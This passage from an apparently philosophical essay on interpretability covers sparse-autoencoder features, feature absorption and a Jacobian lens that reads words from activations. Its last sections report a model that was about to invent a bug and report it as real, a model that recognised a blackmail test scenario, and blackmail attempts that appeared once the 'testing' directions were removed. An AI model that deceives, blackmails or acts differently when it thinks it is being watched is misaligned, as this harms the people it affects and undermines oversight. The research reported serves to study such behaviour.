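The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at 0 on any given text, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the activity penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Sparsity is imposed in the hope that the features will match the network's concepts. Any one text plausibly involves few of those concepts, so a description in terms of them would be sparse, but a description that doesn't use them could be sparse too.

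### Labels from the strongest examples

A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which the feature is most active and describing what they share. In 2023 OpenAI automated this for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A second model predicted each neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

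Suppose the wet-street feature has a strength of 1.4 when it rains and 1.0 when only the sprinkler runs. The 20 strongest examples will all be about rain, and the obvious label is "rain". Random examples could reveal the sprinkler cases, but if the sprinkler ran on only 1% of days, there would still be a 63% chance that 20 random firings all came from rainy days.

The score wouldn't reveal the mistake either. If the feature were simply on or off, predictions based on the label "rain" would have a correlation of 0.85 with the real activations, or 0.98 if the sprinkler ran on 1% of days. Rainy examples can't favour "rain" over "wet pavement", however many there are, and choosing the strongest examples tends to leave out the reports that could distinguish the two labels, such as one about a burst pipe.

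*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) addresses a related problem, that one description may not be enough for a feature. PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. OpenAI had called one GPT-2 XL neuron "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to respond to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions of that neuron's clusters were very different from each other, and included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

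The method produces five descriptions for every feature, so their number isn't evidence that a feature represents five concepts. The researchers therefore also measured how similar the descriptions were, and tested whether each feature was more active on new text written to fit a description than on ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, and the average over all five was 0.65. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among neurons, these figures fell to 0.65 and 0.52. So the descriptions contain information about the neurons, but taking the best of five overstates their overall quality, and many are weak.

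Such a neuron could represent a strange disjunction or have several contents. It could also be only part of a vehicle, if later layers read it together with other neurons that indicate which kind of text is present. Lists of the inputs that excite the neuron can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they don't show how the network uses it.

### What excites a feature and what it does

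A researcher can also label a feature by its effect on the output, for example by amplifying it and seeing which words become more likely. Sometimes this label agrees with the one based on the inputs that activate the feature. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

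Labels based on inputs suit the information view of content, because they describe what a feature tracks. Labels based on outputs only partly suit the use view, because they describe a feature's effect but not why that effect is useful, and the use view needs both to determine content. A beaver's tail slap makes other beavers dive, so a label based on its effects would be "dive", although for Millikan the slap means danger. Similarly, if the street model only gives advice about umbrellas, its feature would get the label "wet pavement" from its inputs and "umbrella" from its outputs, while a use theorist would say the feature is about rain.

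In practice, labels based on a feature's inputs often differ from labels based on its outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that input-based labels often failed to capture the effect of amplifying a feature. Output-based labels did better on that test, and combining the two worked best overall. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, cite a stronger result by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who found that the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output.

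Mueller and colleagues tested whether dictionaries separate known concepts. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features predicted only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about 10 of them. Probes identified the concepts considerably better than the features did, except when two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

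The features looked much less separate when Mueller and colleagues intervened. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they took the feature that correlated with it best, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed:

selectivity = change in the target ÷ total change in unrelated values

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. These scores look low because they divide the target's change by the total change in about eight unrelated values. A typical unrelated value changed about half as much as the target at 0.25, and about 15% as much at 0.84. Still, a feature that correlates with only one concept can change several.

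Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interference between features doesn't explain the side effects. Steering at five times the maximum might explain them, since that is far outside the normal range. Another possible explanation is that Mueller and colleagues chose each feature for what it detects. They also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the output, which is a fairer test for anyone who wants to control a model.

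Some experiments that look causal measure a feature's effect on a probe, not whether the model itself uses the feature. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked for features that encode relations between words, such as "opposite" or "more general". They chose the features that a probe weighted most heavily, then removed or added them and measured the change in the same probe's output. The output changed reliably in Llama 3.1 8B, but we would expect that because the features were chosen for their influence on the probe. Diera and Scherp accordingly make no claim about the words the model then predicts.

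### Whether the features belong to the network

The sparsity penalty can produce features that don't match the network's own directions. Suppose the street model's activations contain a direction w for wet pavement and a direction r, at right angles to it, for rain. A report that mentions only the sprinkler produces w, and a report of rain produces w + r. A dictionary with one feature for w and one for r represents a report of rain using both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second feature points along w + r instead, it can reconstruct the rain report alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every report perfectly, so training favours the one with the w + r feature because its penalty is lower.

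In the lower-loss dictionary, the feature along w does not activate when a report mentions rain. Someone who read the examples that activate it most strongly might well label it "sprinkler", although w is present for all wet pavement.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found this effect in real dictionaries and named it *feature absorption*. One feature seemed to detect words that begin with S, but it failed to fire on "short" because a more specific feature for that word fired instead. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem. Others have since reduced it with nested dictionaries, in which a small set of features must reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages that set to keep general features. This improvement is good evidence against the claim that absorption is unavoidable, but it also confirms that the training method affects which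 features people find.

The features in a dictionary also depend on the random starting values used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in these values. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Dictionaries trained with the penalty above were more stable than those that keep only the k strongest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Absorption shows that some differences between dictionaries are different ways of dividing up the same information. Other differences may arise because each dictionary finds a different sample from a much longer list of features. At the least, we need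 further evidence before we treat a feature that appears in only one training run as part of the network.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic labels scored about as well as labels for the trained models. This can happen because text has a sparse structure, since each passage uses few of the words in the language, and random layers preserve much of that structure. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing.

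The usual reply is that features in trained networks are often more abstract, such as a feature that responds to the same idea in several languages or in pictures. There is no reason to expect a random network to treat those inputs alike. The reply is strong for individual features of that kind, but it doesn't show that the average label score is evidence that a dictionary has found what a network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such score with one from a random network, as careful researchers already do with probes.

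### The strong feature hypothesis

The *strong feature hypothesis* is that a network's whole computation consists of features, which are concepts with their own directions in the network. This is a stronger claim than that some concepts have such directions. If it were true, we could learn everything the network represents from a complete dictionary of its features and the connections between them.

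Some evidence supports the idea that a network's activations are built from separate features. A network can store many more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once, and dictionaries find large numbers of features that people can recognise. Mueller and colleagues also found additive effects, which we would expect if features contributed separately to the output.

Lewis Smith (2024) argued against the hypothesis in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, using an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer might say of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This could be a true and useful description of how the program plays, even if nothing inside the program represents that rule. The tendency might come from many evaluations of positions, none of which is about when to move the queen. A search for the feature "get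 the queen out early" would then fail, however good the dictionary was.

A defender could answer that the program represents the evaluations but not the rule, so a dictionary that left out the rule would still be complete. I think this saves the hypothesis, but only as a claim about representation.

If a feature dictionary covers only what a network explicitly represents, even a complete one could leave out the tendencies that a safety assessor most wants to know about.

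There are also known exceptions to the idea that each concept has one direction. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A dictionary may break the circle into seven features, one for each day, and so hide the arrangement that makes the calculation possible. We could call the whole circle a feature, but then we would need a way to find features that are not single directions. None of these objections rules out the weaker claim that many concepts have directions, which is enough for most practical work.

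### Reading words from activations

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method that supplies its own labels. They use it to look for what a model is disposed to say, whether or not the model says it. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a small part of its information to many specialised processes, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

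The method starts with a small change to the activations at one layer and one position in a text. This change alters the final layer's activations at the same position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the rate of change and average it over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

They then use J in place of all the remaining layers:

word scores = softmax(U·norm(J·h))

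Here U is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result, called the Jacobian lens, is a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because a state might lead to a word in one context for reasons specific to that context. Each token also has its own direction, so researchers can swap one word's direction for another's.

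Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate word, such as "spider", worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the intermediate word to compute the answer, though the direction for "spider" could already contain some of the direction for "8". Neel Nanda raises a similar worry about countries and their capitals in a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a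 Global Workspace in Language Models*. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for French things, which the model might combine with a direction for capital cities. Nanda finds the evidence from the layers convincing overall. He replicated the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, though on some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well in that model.

### Whether the word names the content

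If a state disposes a model to say "spider", is the state about spiders?

The best evidence that a direction can represent more than a word to be said comes from testing one swap on several questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. A direction that only made the model say "China" would not have produced those answers. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first, and 101 did so at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the evidence is much stronger for some words than for others.

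Many words on the lens's lists don't name what the state is about. After Sonnet 4.5 read the single word "shark", the list included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The model may have been representing sea life in general, with these words as the nearest available labels. When Gurnee and colleagues made the model choose an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared on the list. That word doesn't name anything, though a disposition to say it may well indicate conflict.

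Even an accurate word can leave it unclear what a state represents. "Fake" appeared when a model read a test scenario about blackmail, when it read fabricated search results, and when it was about to invent a software bug and report it as real. An auditor can't tell from the word whether the model is judging its situation, judging somebody else's text or planning a deception. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a collection of concepts without showing how they fit together. A state that makes a model more likely to say "rain" could be part of the thought that it rained or the thought that it didn't, so the lens is better suited to identifying a state's subject than how the state represents that subject.

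In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "testing" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. This is weak evidence about what the directions represent, because the method selects them for their tendency to produce those words. The model also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal. This change is more informative, because it suggests that the directions had helped lead the model to treat the situation as a test.

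A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared on the list. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to "65" but didn't change where the model broke its lines. So a model can carry a line's length in its internal state and use it without being disposed to name the number. Nanda points out that many concepts have no single token, and he expects the lens both to miss concepts and to report some that aren't there.

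A state can also be present during a task that doesn't depend on it. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was on the list whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the passage's language, and changed its example of an author who wrote in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. It must therefore have another state that carries information about the language and guides its writing. An information theorist could say that both states are about Spanish. For a use theorist, the experiment shows which tasks each state helps with, and so which successes could give it its content.

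Suppose the lens showed "rain" whenever a report implied that the street was wet. The feature might be about rain, or it might be about wet pavement and produce the word because people who mention wet pavement often mention rain next. A researcher could swap "rain" for "sprinkler" and ask the model whether the sky was cloudy and whether the ground is slippery. If the feature is about rain, the swap should change the answer about the sky but not the answer about the ground, because both rain and sprinklers make the ground slippery.
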